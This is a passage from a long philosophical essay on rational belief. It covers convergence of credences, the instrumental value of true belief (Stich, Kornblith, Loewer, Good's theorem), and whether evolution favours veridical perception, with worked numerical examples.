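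Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that Joyce's accuracy argument also doesn't connect an agent's credences to her actions, while representation theorems give no reason to think that the probabilities they construct are her credences. Easwaran proposes starting with Joyce's credences and deriving rules for preference from them.

### Do coherent agents come to agree?

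An agent's credences can be coherent at one moment and still be wildly wrong, but evidence might correct them. Suppose two observers, Ann and Ben, watch the robot's door, which opens on 30 percent of pushes. Both are sure that its chance of opening is either 30 or 60 percent. Ann gives the 60 percent hypothesis a credence of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1, and both update by the laws of probability.

| Pushes seen | Openings seen | Ann's credence that the next push opens the door | Ben's |
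| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general result of this kind in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, it concerns two agents who see the same endless stream of data but start with different probabilities for it, P and Q. If P gives positive probability to every event that Q does, then with probability 1 according to Q, their forecasts merge, which means that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the whole future shrinks to zero. If P and Q agree on which events have probability zero, both agents are certain in advance that their forecasts will merge.

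If Q is the real probabilities, the result about agreement becomes a result about truth. An agent who has not ruled out anything that might really happen will eventually predict as well as someone who knew those probabilities from the start. The condition is essential. For example, a third observer who is sure that the door's chance of opening is either 60 or 80 percent will grow more certain of 60 percent as pushes fail, but her estimate will never fall below it.

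It is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose an observer spreads her credence smoothly over every chance from 0 to 1. Her forecast for the next push will approach 0.30, but she will always give probability zero to the claim that the long-run share of openings is exactly 30 percent, as she does for any other exact figure.

In *Convergence of opinions*, Vovk (2023) proved that if two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the infinite future, either their forecasts converge or the data discredit at least one of them. Roughly, the data discredit a forecaster if someone risking only a limited stake could win an unlimited amount by betting at the forecaster's odds. This is a sensible rule for disputes, but agreement is not the same as truth, since two people with the same bad forecasts agree from the start.

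All these results concern forecasts of what the agents will observe. The orbit experiments showed that such forecasts can be good without being based on the right mechanism.

### Beliefs too dangerous to test

Ann and Ben only watch, but an agent that acts also decides which evidence it will get, and it may avoid the evidence that would correct it.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied this problem in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), using AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner. AIXI gives some credence to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to worlds with shorter programs. But which programs are short depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter showed that some languages give AIXI a dogmatic *prior* (its credences before any evidence). It is then nearly certain that departing from some fixed way of acting leads to a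 hell where it never gets any reward again. As long as it expects even a modest reward from carrying on, it never departs, so it never finds out that there is no hell.

For example, suppose a robot chooses between two doors each day. It knows that the left door gives a reward of 0.1. It has a credence of 0.95 that the right door is a trap that ends all rewards for good, and 0.05 that it gives a reward of 1 every day. The robot therefore expects an average of 0.05 a day from the right door, so it goes left. This teaches it nothing about the right door, so it makes the same choice every day. If the right door is in fact safe, the robot loses nine tenths of the reward it could have had. Yet its choices are coherent, and it gives the truth some credence. Its forecasts of what it will see behind the left door are perfect, so the merging theorem holds. An ideal agent never expects to lose by looking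 at free evidence, as the next section explains, but this evidence isn't free, because the robot would have to open a door that it thinks would probably end all its rewards.

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter examined how much exploration would be enough. An *asymptotically optimal* agent is one whose prospects approach the best available from wherever it is, in every world it might inhabit. They proved that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. However many times the right door has failed to give a reward, it might have started giving one since the last try, and the agent can find out only by trying it again.

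So every event the agent could cause eventually either happens or becomes impossible for it to cause. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. In a dangerous world, losing that ability usually means that something has disabled the agent, though a chess program that cannot destroy itself is not disabled. The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a "heaven", where it can count on nearly maximal rewards forever and stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents that existed at the time. An agent that has destroyed itself still counts as optimal, because nothing it could do would now make any difference.

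Richens and colleagues avoid the problem in their world-model theorem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. When some mistakes are permanent, no agent can be sure that it will both survive and learn everything that matters, and a sensible agent will leave some of its false beliefs untested.

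## The usefulness of true belief

An agent whose choices and credences are coherent can still be wrong about nearly everything. If rational agents need true beliefs, it is more likely because true beliefs are useful than because coherence requires them. Someone who knows where the water is will usually get a drink sooner than someone who is mistaken. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that this doesn't give us any special reason to value truth, and several philosophers have tried to answer him.

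### Truth and its rivals

Stich (1991), summarizing two chapters of his 1990 book *The Fragmentation of Reason*, imagines a powerful genie who offers to change how we reason. One of the changes would give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich thinks most people would not find this offer especially tempting once they saw clearly what truth is.

His argument starts from the assumption that beliefs are states of the brain. Such a state is true or false only under some mapping from brain states to claims. For the belief that Thales drank water, the mapping we find natural links one part of the belief to a certain ancient sage and another part to H₂O, so the belief is true if and only if that sage drank H₂O. Another mapping links the second part to "H₂O or XYZ", where XYZ is an imaginary liquid that resembles water but has a different chemistry. Under that mapping the belief is true*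 or false* (read "true-star" and "false-star") rather than true or false. There are countless other mappings, each with its own rival to truth.

Stich sees nothing special about the way we map beliefs to truth conditions. The mapping relies on causal chains between words or thoughts and things, and the chain from "Socrates" to Socrates has little in common with the one from "quark" to quarks, except that common sense accepts both as determining what the word refers to. He concludes that we have no reason to want true beliefs for their own sake, and that some alternative to truth would probably serve us better.

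In his best-known case, Harry's morning flight leaves at eight, but he thinks it leaves at nine, so he misses it, and the plane crashes. A belief is true* exactly when it is true, except that the belief that Harry's flight leaves at nine is true* and the belief that it leaves at eight is not. Harry is better off with true* beliefs than with true ones.

Relabelling Harry's brain states would not have saved him. In the case where he survives, he does so because he is in a different brain state, one that makes him leave home later. In *The Value of Truth*, Loewer (1993) therefore calls the discussion of alternative mappings irrelevant to whether truth is useful. The usefulness of truth depends instead on whether another policy for forming beliefs would serve us better than trying to form true ones.

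Truth may still be useful even if a better policy exists. *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (Wrenn 2010) gives the example of riding a moped to work, which can be a pretty good way to get there even if there are faster and more reliable ones. It also doesn't matter much that our mapping is a cultural accident. Loewer points out that what counts as money depends on people's attitudes, and nobody concludes from this that money is worthless.

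Stich made a more radical suggestion in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991), a reply to his critics. He argued that some ways of storing and processing information might be so unlike ours that our mapping would not apply to them. The states involved would be neither true nor false, yet an agent could use them to track its surroundings and might act extremely well. Stich did not describe such a system in detail, and he conceded that how well our own minds produce true beliefs is an empirical question on which he had little evidence.

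### Kornblith's reply

Hilary Kornblith answered Stich in a 1993 paper, "Epistemic Normativity". As McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone has desires, and tries to fulfil them by weighing the costs and benefits of different actions.
2. This weighing relies on beliefs, so everyone has a practical reason to want beliefs that help to fulfil their desires.
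3. True beliefs help with this, whatever the desires are.
4. So everyone has a practical reason to want true beliefs.
5. So everyone has a practical reason to want ways of forming beliefs that tend to produce true ones.

The argument doesn't assume that anyone cares about truth as such. It applies to more than beliefs about which action is best, because those beliefs depend on many others. A traveller who wants to be right about when to leave home needs to be right about the timetable, the traffic and the day of the week.

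To show that truth beats its rivals, Kornblith compares two minds choosing a toaster. One forms true beliefs, and the other forms whatever beliefs best promote its owner's happiness. He argues that the second mind will give its owner pleasant beliefs about the toasters, not beliefs about which one to buy. Selim Berker, in his seminar handout *The Value of True Belief* (2011), finds this baffling. A bad toaster makes its owner less happy, so a mind that formed the best beliefs for happiness would take that into account. By definition, it can never do worse at promoting happiness than the mind that forms true beliefs. Berker adds that the argument shows at most that some true beliefs are useful, since someone whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in Harvard Yard gains nothing from a true belief about infinite sets.

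McGrath thinks Kornblith has shown that we have a reason to want true beliefs, but not that we have more reason to want them than to want a mixture of true and false ones. False beliefs about oncoming cars, steep drops and toasters are likely to hurt us. But someone might do better with flattering beliefs about herself, or with whatever political and religious beliefs the leaders of her culture endorse. Kornblith could reply that nobody can follow a policy of believing the truth except where falsehood is more useful. Whether people can keep reasoning accurately about cars while reasoning less accurately about other things is a question for psychology.

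McGrath's other objection is about particular beliefs. He thinks his cat is outside until his wife mentions that it is asleep on the bookshelf and he turns and sees it. He now has a very strong reason to give up his belief. This reason probably does not come from the benefits of having true beliefs in general. When McGrath moves his car a few feet onto a quiet street, he has a reason to wear a seatbelt only because wearing one is a good habit. That reason is weak, and a little discomfort could outweigh it. On a busy motorway, his reason to wear one is strong and comes from the danger itself. His reason to give up his belief about the cat is more like the reason he has on the motorway.

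If McGrath is right, someone who changes her mind on seeing the cat is responding to the cat and need not have any policy about truth. Gélineau (2025) similarly argues in *The true, the good and the justified* that the value of truth explains only some of the norms for belief, and that others come from the proper working of the mechanisms that form and revise beliefs.

### What the truth is worth

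Kornblith's argument doesn't establish how useful true beliefs are. Loewer calculates this for an agent with coherent credences who maximises expected utility. The agent has to choose between two acts, d and d′, and doesn't know whether S is the case.

| | S (probability 0.6) | Not S (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| d′ | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

If she has to choose now, she chooses d, which is worth 6. If she can first find out whether S, she will choose d when she learns S and d′ when she learns not S. This is worth

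> 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2,

so finding out is worth 9.2 − 6 = 3.2 to her.

Now suppose that she trusts a procedure that always gives her the false belief about S. She chooses d′ if S is the case and d if it is not, and gets nothing either way. She could have had 6 by choosing in ignorance. Using true*, a rival to truth that sometimes agrees with it, is better than using this procedure but never better than using truth. If true and true* agree about S with probability q, whichever way S turns out, the policy of forming true* beliefs has an expected payoff of 9.2q, which is less than 6 unless q is at least about 0.65.

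Harry's case is harder, because he can check when his flight leaves but not whether it will crash. In Loewer's version, he has to leave home at seven to catch an eight o'clock flight. He thinks his flight is equally likely to leave at eight or nine, and that the eight o'clock plane has a 2 percent chance of crashing.

| | Flight at eight, crash (0.01) | Flight at eight, no crash (0.49) | Flight at nine (0.50) | Expected utility |
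| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave home at seven | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Leave home at eight | 8 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |

If Harry doesn't check, he leaves at seven. If he checks and believes what he finds, his prospects are as follows:

- When the flight is at eight, he leaves at seven. This is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.
- When the flight is at nine, he leaves at eight. This is worth 11.
- The average is 10.4, so checking is worth 0.5 to him.

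The rival policy is to believe "nine" on finding that the flight is at eight, and "eight" on finding that it is at nine. Harry then misses the eight o'clock flight, which is worth 8, or arrives needlessly early for the nine o'clock one, which is worth 10. The average is 9.0. This is 1.4 less than he gets by believing the truth, and 0.9 less than he gets by not checking. (Loewer prints 8.9 and 1.5, because he takes the loss from leaving early for the nine o'clock flight to be 1.2 instead of 1.)

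In the story, the plane crashes, and the false belief saves Harry's life. But a good bet can lose. You should accept a bet that pays you $1,000 if the next card is not an ace and costs you $1,000 if it is, even though an ace will sometimes come up.

The calculation also uses Harry's own credences, which may be badly wrong. If the eight o'clock plane really had a 40 percent chance of crashing while Harry still put it at 2 percent, seeking the truth would be worth only 8.5, and the rival policy would still be worth 9.0. Loewer admits that such situations are possible and has no proof that they are rare. He appeals to experience instead. People who look at accurate timetables catch more trains, and doctors who run tests before treating patients get better results. This is good evidence about ordinary life, but it does not prove that seeking the truth is the better policy for every rational agent.

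### Choosing to be wrong

Loewer doubts that anyone could knowingly adopt the rival policy. Believing S commits anyone who has the concept of truth to S being true. If an agent knows that a procedure makes her believe S only when S is false, she will conclude that S is false and stop believing it. To calculate the rival policy's value, Loewer has to suppose that the agent chooses it and then forgets that she did.

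This also explains why an informant who always lies can be as useful as one who is always right. If the agent in the first problem knows that he always lies, she chooses d′ when he says "S" and d when he says "not S", and she gains the full 3.2. She lost 6 with the false beliefs only because she trusted them.

Nobody could help Harry by telling him that the rival policy is the best one for him, either. He would infer that the eight o'clock plane was likely to crash, and could then believe the truth about the departure time and stay at home. Loewer also considers a policy of always having whichever belief leads to the best result. On the figures above, this would be worth 10.48, slightly more than the 10.4 for truth. But Harry could follow it only if he, or some deity arranging his beliefs, knew whether the plane would crash. Learning that as well as the departure time would also be worth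 10.48, so the extra value comes from knowing one more truth rather than from believing something false.

Loewer states the argument for people who have the concept of truth, but an agent can correct for a bad source without that concept. A traveller can learn that when a certain screen shows "eight", the departure is at nine, just as the robot could learn how its gauge relates to the door. She can then act on this without thinking of any belief, or even the screen, as true or false.

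### Free evidence

Loewer's calculations build on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state the theorem as the claim that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing. An observation is relevant unless the agent is certain it has no bearing on her decision.

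The proof compares two quantities. If p runs over the possible results of looking, h over the facts that matter to the decision, and a over the available acts, Good shows that

> Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h and p) × a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h) × a(h),

where Cr is the agent's credence and a(h) is the utility of act a if h is the case. The left side is the value of looking first, when she can pick the best act for each result. The right side is the value of picking one act for all results. She could still pick that same act after looking, whatever she saw, so the left side can't be smaller.

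Even unreliable evidence can help. In Loewer's first problem, the agent might have a test that is equally reliable whether or not S is the case.

| Chance that the test is right | Value of testing first | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 80 percent | 7.36 | 1.36 |
| 60 percent | 6 | 0 |

A test that is right 60 percent of the time is useless to her, because she would choose d whatever it showed. It does no harm either, as long as she knows how reliable it is.

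Real evidence usually fails one of the theorem's conditions, because gathering and processing it almost always takes time and energy (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019). The agent in the first problem should give up no more than 3.2 to learn whether S is true, and Harry should give up no more than 0.5 to learn his departure time.

The theorem also assumes that looking does not affect anything the acts' success depends on. This rules out cases where an opponent can see what the agent knows. If d and d′ are bets with a bookmaker who closes the book when he sees her check the result, a free look costs her 6. The assumption also rules out cases where beliefs have effects of their own. A climber who is sure she can jump a crevasse may be more likely to make it than one who has just learned how many people fell in. Berker mentions evidence that most people think they are better drivers, healthier and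 better looking than average, and says one plausible explanation is that such beliefs are useful even when false.

Agents who dislike risk may also avoid free evidence. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and someone can choose one ticket from each of two pairs:

| | 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket A | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Ticket B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
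| Ticket C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| Ticket D | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

Most people prefer B to A but C to D. These preferences violate Savage's condition about outcomes that two acts share. Suppose such a person can find out whether the number is above 11 before choosing between A and B. If it is, both tickets pay the same. If it isn't, she has to choose between a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. If she would then take the chance, looking first amounts to choosing A, which she currently thinks is worse than B, so she should prefer not to look. If she would take the certain million instead, looking before choosing between C and D amounts to choosing D, which she currently thinks is worse than C, so she should prefer not to look there.

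Lara Buchak, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), describes situations in which the possible gains from good evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. It is controversial whether rational people can be averse to risk in this way. One objection is that a bookmaker could charge such people money for keeping information from them. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if such risk aversion can be rational, avoiding evidence may be commendable even from the point of view of accuracy.

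Finally, Ahmed and Salow question Good's assumption that an observer learns exactly one of several mutually exclusive results. They imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 positions. A glance tells you where the hand is to within one position, so if it is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these three are even, although the hand is at an odd position. You can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even" for 60 cents each, and a winning bet pays a dollar. After a glance, you will always buy the wrong one, because two of the three positions you consider possible favor it. If you could tell exactly what the glance had taught you, you could work out the hand's position, but on their account you can't. Some philosophers deny that evidence ever works like this. If it does, a rational agent can have a reason not to look even when looking costs nothing.

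### Success without a concept of truth

Wrenn accepts that true beliefs often go with success but denies that their truth explains it. If one brand of hammer is blue and sturdy and another is yellow and fragile, the blue hammers drive nails better, but not because they are blue. Wrenn calls a belief about how to achieve a goal *helpful* if acting on it would achieve that goal. A true belief can fail to be helpful, as when someone rightly believes that aspirin will cure her headache but takes a sugar pill that a prankster has put in the aspirin bottle. And if a belief is helpful, its truth can't make success more likely, since acting on it is already certain to succeed. Wrenn concludes that truth, like the hammers' colour, is at best a sign of what is useful.

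This argument seems to prove too much. If a hammer would drive in a nail when used, then using it is certain to drive the nail in, and the hammer's sturdiness can't make that any more certain. Yet its sturdiness is a large part of why it would drive in the nail. In the same way, the truth of a belief about the timetable often explains why acting on it gets a traveller to the airport on time.

But agents can also succeed without the relevant beliefs. Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with a more basic principle: make your action depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up, even if you don't learn the answer. Suppose the agent in Loewer's first problem can't find out whether S, but she has a machine that can, and she can program it to carry out d if S and d′ otherwise. She gets the full 9.2, though her credence in S is still 0.6.

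The benefit here comes from a state in the machine that varies with S. The argument from usefulness therefore more directly supports a need for tracking than a need for truth-evaluable belief. Beliefs have the practical advantage that one belief can guide many different actions. Harry can use his belief about his departure time to set an alarm, order a taxi and tell a friend when to expect him, without a separate machine for each.

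The usefulness of true beliefs also doesn't make an agent value truth for its own sake. In Loewer's first problem, the agent would pay up to 3.2 for the truth about S, but she would pay nothing if d paid 10 whether or not S was the case. Loewer thinks that true beliefs are also valuable for their own sake, but his calculations don't depend on that.

They don't depend on a concept of truth either. They concern S, the acts and the payoffs, and the agent doesn't have to think about her own beliefs. Ahmed and Salow give the old example of Chrysippus' dog, which loses sight of its prey where three paths meet. It smells nothing on the first two and sets off down the third. This is rational given what the dog believes, even though it doesn't know that it has beliefs.

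To consider the genie's offer of more true beliefs, an agent would have to think about whether its beliefs are true. An agent that can do this may be able to improve its methods in ways the dog can't. But the dog doesn't need to understand the offer to benefit from being right about the path.

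## True and false belief under natural selection

True beliefs are usually useful, and animals with useless beliefs leave fewer offspring. But this doesn't ensure that animals' beliefs are mostly true, because accuracy affects reproduction only by affecting what an animal does. *Fusions of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who thinks the main job of brains is to get the parts of the body where they need to be for the animal to survive. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes further and argues that selection has hidden the real world from us almost completely. On his *interface theory of perception*, the objects we see are like icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the computer without showing them how it works inside.

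### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Hoffman's best-known argument is a theorem that he published with Prakash, Stephens and colleagues in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021). It compares two animals with the same senses. Both choose between options such as foods, and both know how common each food is, how likely it is to give off each smell, and how much it adds to fitness. They use this information differently:

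- The "Truth" animal works out which food each smell most probably comes from. It treats these guesses as settled and picks the smell whose food is worth the most.
- The "Fitness-only" animal averages the values of all the foods a smell might come from, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the smell with the highest average.

A 2017 preprint of the paper gives this example:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smell 1 | Chance of smell 2 | Fitness value |
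| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Smell 1 most probably comes from B and smell 2 from C, so the Truth animal picks smell 1. But smell 2 has a 1 in 5 chance of coming from the very nourishing A, compared with only 1 in 13 for smell 1. The average value is 5 for smell 1 and 6.6 for smell 2, so the Fitness-only animal picks smell 2 and does better.

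An animal that always picks the option with the highest average payoff does at least as well, on average, as one that chooses any other way. In an evolutionary game, a strategy eventually takes over the population if it earns at least as much as its rival against either kind of opponent, and more against at least one. The preprint claims that, across all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that the payoff-maximizing strategy takes over is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensory states. This lower bound is 0.5 for five states and 0.98 for 101.

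This figure is doubtful. The proof divides the n ways the two animals could favour the same option by n(n − 1)/2, which counts only pairs of different options. With two sensory states, this gives a probability of 2 that the animals agree, which is impossible. The calculation also assumes that the two animals' favourites are unrelated, but if smells left little doubt about the food, both animals would nearly always choose the same option.

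A more basic problem is that the Fitness-only animal relies on the truth at least as much as its rival. It uses accurate probabilities for every food, while the Truth animal discards everything except its best guess. The winner is an agent with accurate credences that maximises expected utility. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) therefore examines whether an animal in Hoffman's models needs the truth to maximise fitness or can take a short cut. An animal born with a liking for smell 2 would make the right choice without any probabilities. But if food A died out, smell 1 would become the better choice, by 3.75 to 3.25, and the inborn liking would make the animal choose wrongly.

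Prakash and colleagues reply that they described both animals as making inferences about the world only so that the two could compete on equal terms. They think perception isn't inference about an objective world. But the theorem shows only that an animal unsure about its surroundings shouldn't act as if its best guess were certain. An animal that tracks its surroundings well can avoid that mistake, so the theorem doesn't establish their view.

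### Two categories and two needs

Hoffman's earlier simulations bear more directly on tracking, because they compare ways of sorting the world into categories. Both sides in this debate call categories *veridical* if they preserve order, so that everything in one category is greater than everything in the next. "Little" and "much" are veridical in this sense, but "near the best amount" and "far from it" are not, because "far from it" includes both the smallest and largest amounts.

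Many resources are best in moderate amounts. An animal can die from too little water or too much. Suppose a newt lays its eggs in pools from one to six feet deep, with each depth equally common. Laying is worth 10 at three or four feet, 3 at two or five feet, and nothing at one or six. The newt finds two pools of different depths and can see only which of two categories each belongs to. It picks the pool whose category is better on average, or picks at random if both are in the same category.

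With the categories "near the best depth" (three and four feet) and "far from it", the newt averages 6.6. With "shallow" (one to three feet) and "deep" (four to six), it averages 4.3, the same as if it chose blindly, because both categories contain the same values. The newt does better with the first pair, so Hoffman is right up to this point.

Suppose the newt also hunts in pools, and deeper pools always hold more prey. Hunting is worth 0 in a pool one foot deep and 2 more for each extra foot of depth. The newt knows whether it is hunting or laying, but a given pool looks the same to it in both cases.

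| Categories, by depth in feet | Laying | Hunting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–4 and the rest | 6.6 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| 1–3 and 4–6 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 11.1 |
| 1–2 and 3–6 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 12.1 |

The first division is useless for hunting, because near and far pools hold the same amount of prey on average. The last division is veridical. It is not the best for either need, but no other way of forming two categories gives a higher total for the two together.

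The newt faces this trade-off only because it has so few categories. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026, preprint) examines every way of sorting four equally likely states (00, 01, 10 and 11). An agent that has to name the first digit is always right if it groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. If it groups 00 with 10 and keeps the other two states apart, it has more information about the world (1.5 bits instead of 1) but is right only 75 percent of the time. So accuracy depends on which distinctions the agent makes. As with free evidence, an extra distinction that requires no extra resources never lowers the best accuracy an agent can reach. To always be right about both digits, the agent has to keep all four states apart.

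### Simulations with many goals

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, simulated the evolution of animals with up to 2,000 goals. Each animal saw each of eleven amounts of a resource as one of two colours. In each of 100 rounds, it faced between two and eleven of these amounts and picked one in the colour that was better on average for its current goal. The goal never changed how the amounts looked. Animals that gained more had more offspring, which saw the amounts in the same colours as their parent did, apart from rare mutations. The researchers left out goals like the newt's hunting, for which more is always better, because those would have favoured veridical categories from the start.

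With one goal, veridical categories were the most common kind after 1,500 generations in only 8 percent of simulations, much as Hoffman would expect. The figure rose to 12 percent with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000. Two sufficiently different goals also favored veridical categories, which were the most common kind in 91 percent of simulations when the goals' payoffs overlapped by about half, and in all simulations when they overlapped by about a tenth.

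The usual winners were veridical only in a weak sense. They split the eleven amounts roughly in the middle, so they could often tell more from less but had little information about exact amounts. The result also depends on an animal's perception staying the same whatever its goal. If perception could change with the goal, the animal could use a different interface for each one. Berke and colleagues defend the assumption with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, but they grant that this view of perception is controversial. They also allow that the interface theory may be right about animals with very few goals, such as dung beetles.

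Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), gets a similar result for an animal with a single task. His example is the bark beetle, which chooses trees by smell and bark colour. In his model, the beetle sorts smells into four categories. If the best strength of smell is the same for every tree, the best interface scores 0.67 and the best veridical scheme 0.48. But if a faint smell is best in dark trees and a strong one in light trees, the veridical scheme scores 0.66 and the best interface 0.44. The part of the beetle that registers smell has no information about bark colour, so it can't work out how good the tree is. It does best to pass on the strength of the smell and let another part combine it with the colour.

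Some of Hoffman's critics object that even the interface animal accurately sees how good each option is for it. Hoffman denies this in a rejoinder published in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019). He says perceptions are just good enough to win more fitness points than one's competitors, and don't accurately represent either fitness or the world. But an animal whose perceptions didn't vary with either would choose no better than chance.

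*Interfacing consciousness*, a recent restatement of the interface theory, stresses that payoffs depend on the animal, its state and its possible actions as well as on the world, and so will rarely have the same structure as the world. That may be true of any one set of payoffs, but the newt's two needs have little in common except that both depend on depth, which is why preserving the order of depths serves both.

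The two sides also disagree about the effect of a changing environment. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem survives changing payoffs, since both animals face the same payoffs at any given moment. However, they assume that the animals always know the current payoffs. Angelucci et al. argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that an animal in a changing environment can benefit, up to a point, from picking up information that has no use yet.

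A 2026 preprint, *Between Interface and Truth*, fits both results into one theory. If an animal has one fixed way of perceiving for all its tasks, selection favours exactly the distinctions those tasks require. An animal with one task may need very few distinctions, while an animal with many tasks may need nearly all the distinctions its senses can make. The theorems about agents with many goals support a similar conclusion, although they assume success rather than deriving it from selection.

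### False beliefs that pay

Even if selection favours accurate perception, it might favour some false beliefs. One possible reason is that some mistakes do more harm than others. An animal that flees from a harmless rustle loses a little time, while one that ignores a predator may lose its life. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss developed this idea into *error management theory*, which holds that selection biases animals towards the less harmful mistake.

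But a bias in action doesn't require a false belief. Suppose an animal correctly estimates a 0.05 probability that a predator is nearby. If fleeing loses 1 unit of fitness and being caught loses 100, staying has an expected loss of 5, so the animal should flee. An animal that was certain of a predator would also flee, but its certainty would lead to worse decisions elsewhere. For example, if abandoning the feeding ground for good would lose 20 units, the accurate animal should come back later, but the certain one would stay away.

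A commenter on Leiter Reports (2019) recalls an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal registers a predator as 20 feet away when it is really 30 feet away, and lives longer as a result. The animal could be just as safe by registering the distance correctly and running sooner. If it uses the estimate only for running away, it isn't clear what makes the state a false "20 feet" rather than an accurate "30 feet, so run". The error would show only if the animal also used the estimate for something else, such as judging a jump.

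In 2009 the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed the candidates for *adaptive misbelief*, meaning false beliefs that selection has favoured rather than merely failed to remove. They rejected most of them, noting that cautious action can often provide the benefits that others had credited to false belief. The one kind they found plausible was positive illusions, or inflated views of oneself. These might help by keeping people motivated, which an accurate credence combined with bold action might not do.

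False beliefs may also help by changing how animals treat each other. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) models agents that choose selfishly based on what they believe the payoffs of an interaction are. Mistaken beliefs about these payoffs can evolve and lead the agents to cooperate. Such beliefs are useful to an agent mainly because its neighbours share them. An agent that suddenly saw the payoffs correctly could exploit its neighbours and do better, at least for a while.

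Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a well-known model of overconfidence in 2011. Two animals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both lose some fitness, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each animal may misjudge its own strength by a fixed amount, and it sees its rival's strength with some random error. It claims the resource if it thinks it is the stronger. Overconfidence spreads in this model if the resource is valuable enough compared with the fitness lost in a fight, and if animals are uncertain about their rivals' strength. The uncertainty is necessary because an animal that knew its rival was stronger and ready to fight would only lose by claiming.

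Suppose the resource is worth 10, a fight subtracts 2, and an animal has a 30 percent chance of being the stronger. Claiming is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 if the rival fights, and 10 if the rival backs down. Both are better than the 0 it gets by not claiming, but an unbiased animal in the model won't claim, because it thinks it is probably the weaker. Overconfidence corrects for this poor rule. An animal that could weigh its chance of winning against the prize would claim the resource without overestimating its strength. The model therefore shows that selection can favour overconfidence in animals that can't make this calculation, but not that it would favour overconfidence over accurate credences and a better rule. A false belief might keep its advantage if it also impressed rivals. Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others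 more convincingly.

### Plantinga's argument

In the early 1990s the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that anyone who believes in evolution but not in God should distrust their own mind. Selection acts on behaviour, and beliefs produce behaviour only together with desires. Plantinga imagined a prehistoric man, Paul, who runs away from a tiger because he wants to pet it and thinks running away is the best way to do that. Paul survives just as well as someone who is afraid of tigers. Since many such combinations of belief and desire would have kept our ancestors alive, Plantinga thought the probability that selection gave us mostly true beliefs was either low or impossible to estimate. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including their belief in evolution.

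Hummel, a critic of the interface theory, raised a similar worry that if the theory is true, we can never know it. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman and his co-authors answer that no scientific theory can be proved. This answer misses the difficulty, which is that the evidence for evolution comes from fossils and living things that people have observed, and on the interface theory these are only icons.

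Plantinga's own argument has trouble explaining what Paul does next. If he thinks running away is how one pets an animal, he will also run from a dog he wants to pet. If he thinks this only about tigers, he still takes the tiger to be harmless, so he may leave his child beside it. In each case, he would need another false belief or odd desire to cancel out the first mistake. Someone whose beliefs about tigers are roughly true doesn't need these additions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom *Fusions of Consciousness* also quotes, saw nothing in biology to suggest that cognition has any function other than producing true beliefs. That is too strong if positive illusions are adaptive, but the simulations with many goals do suggest that an animal's errors become harder to sustain as it uses the same information for more purposes. This gives much less support to beliefs about, say, the origin of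 the universe, which rarely affected who had children.

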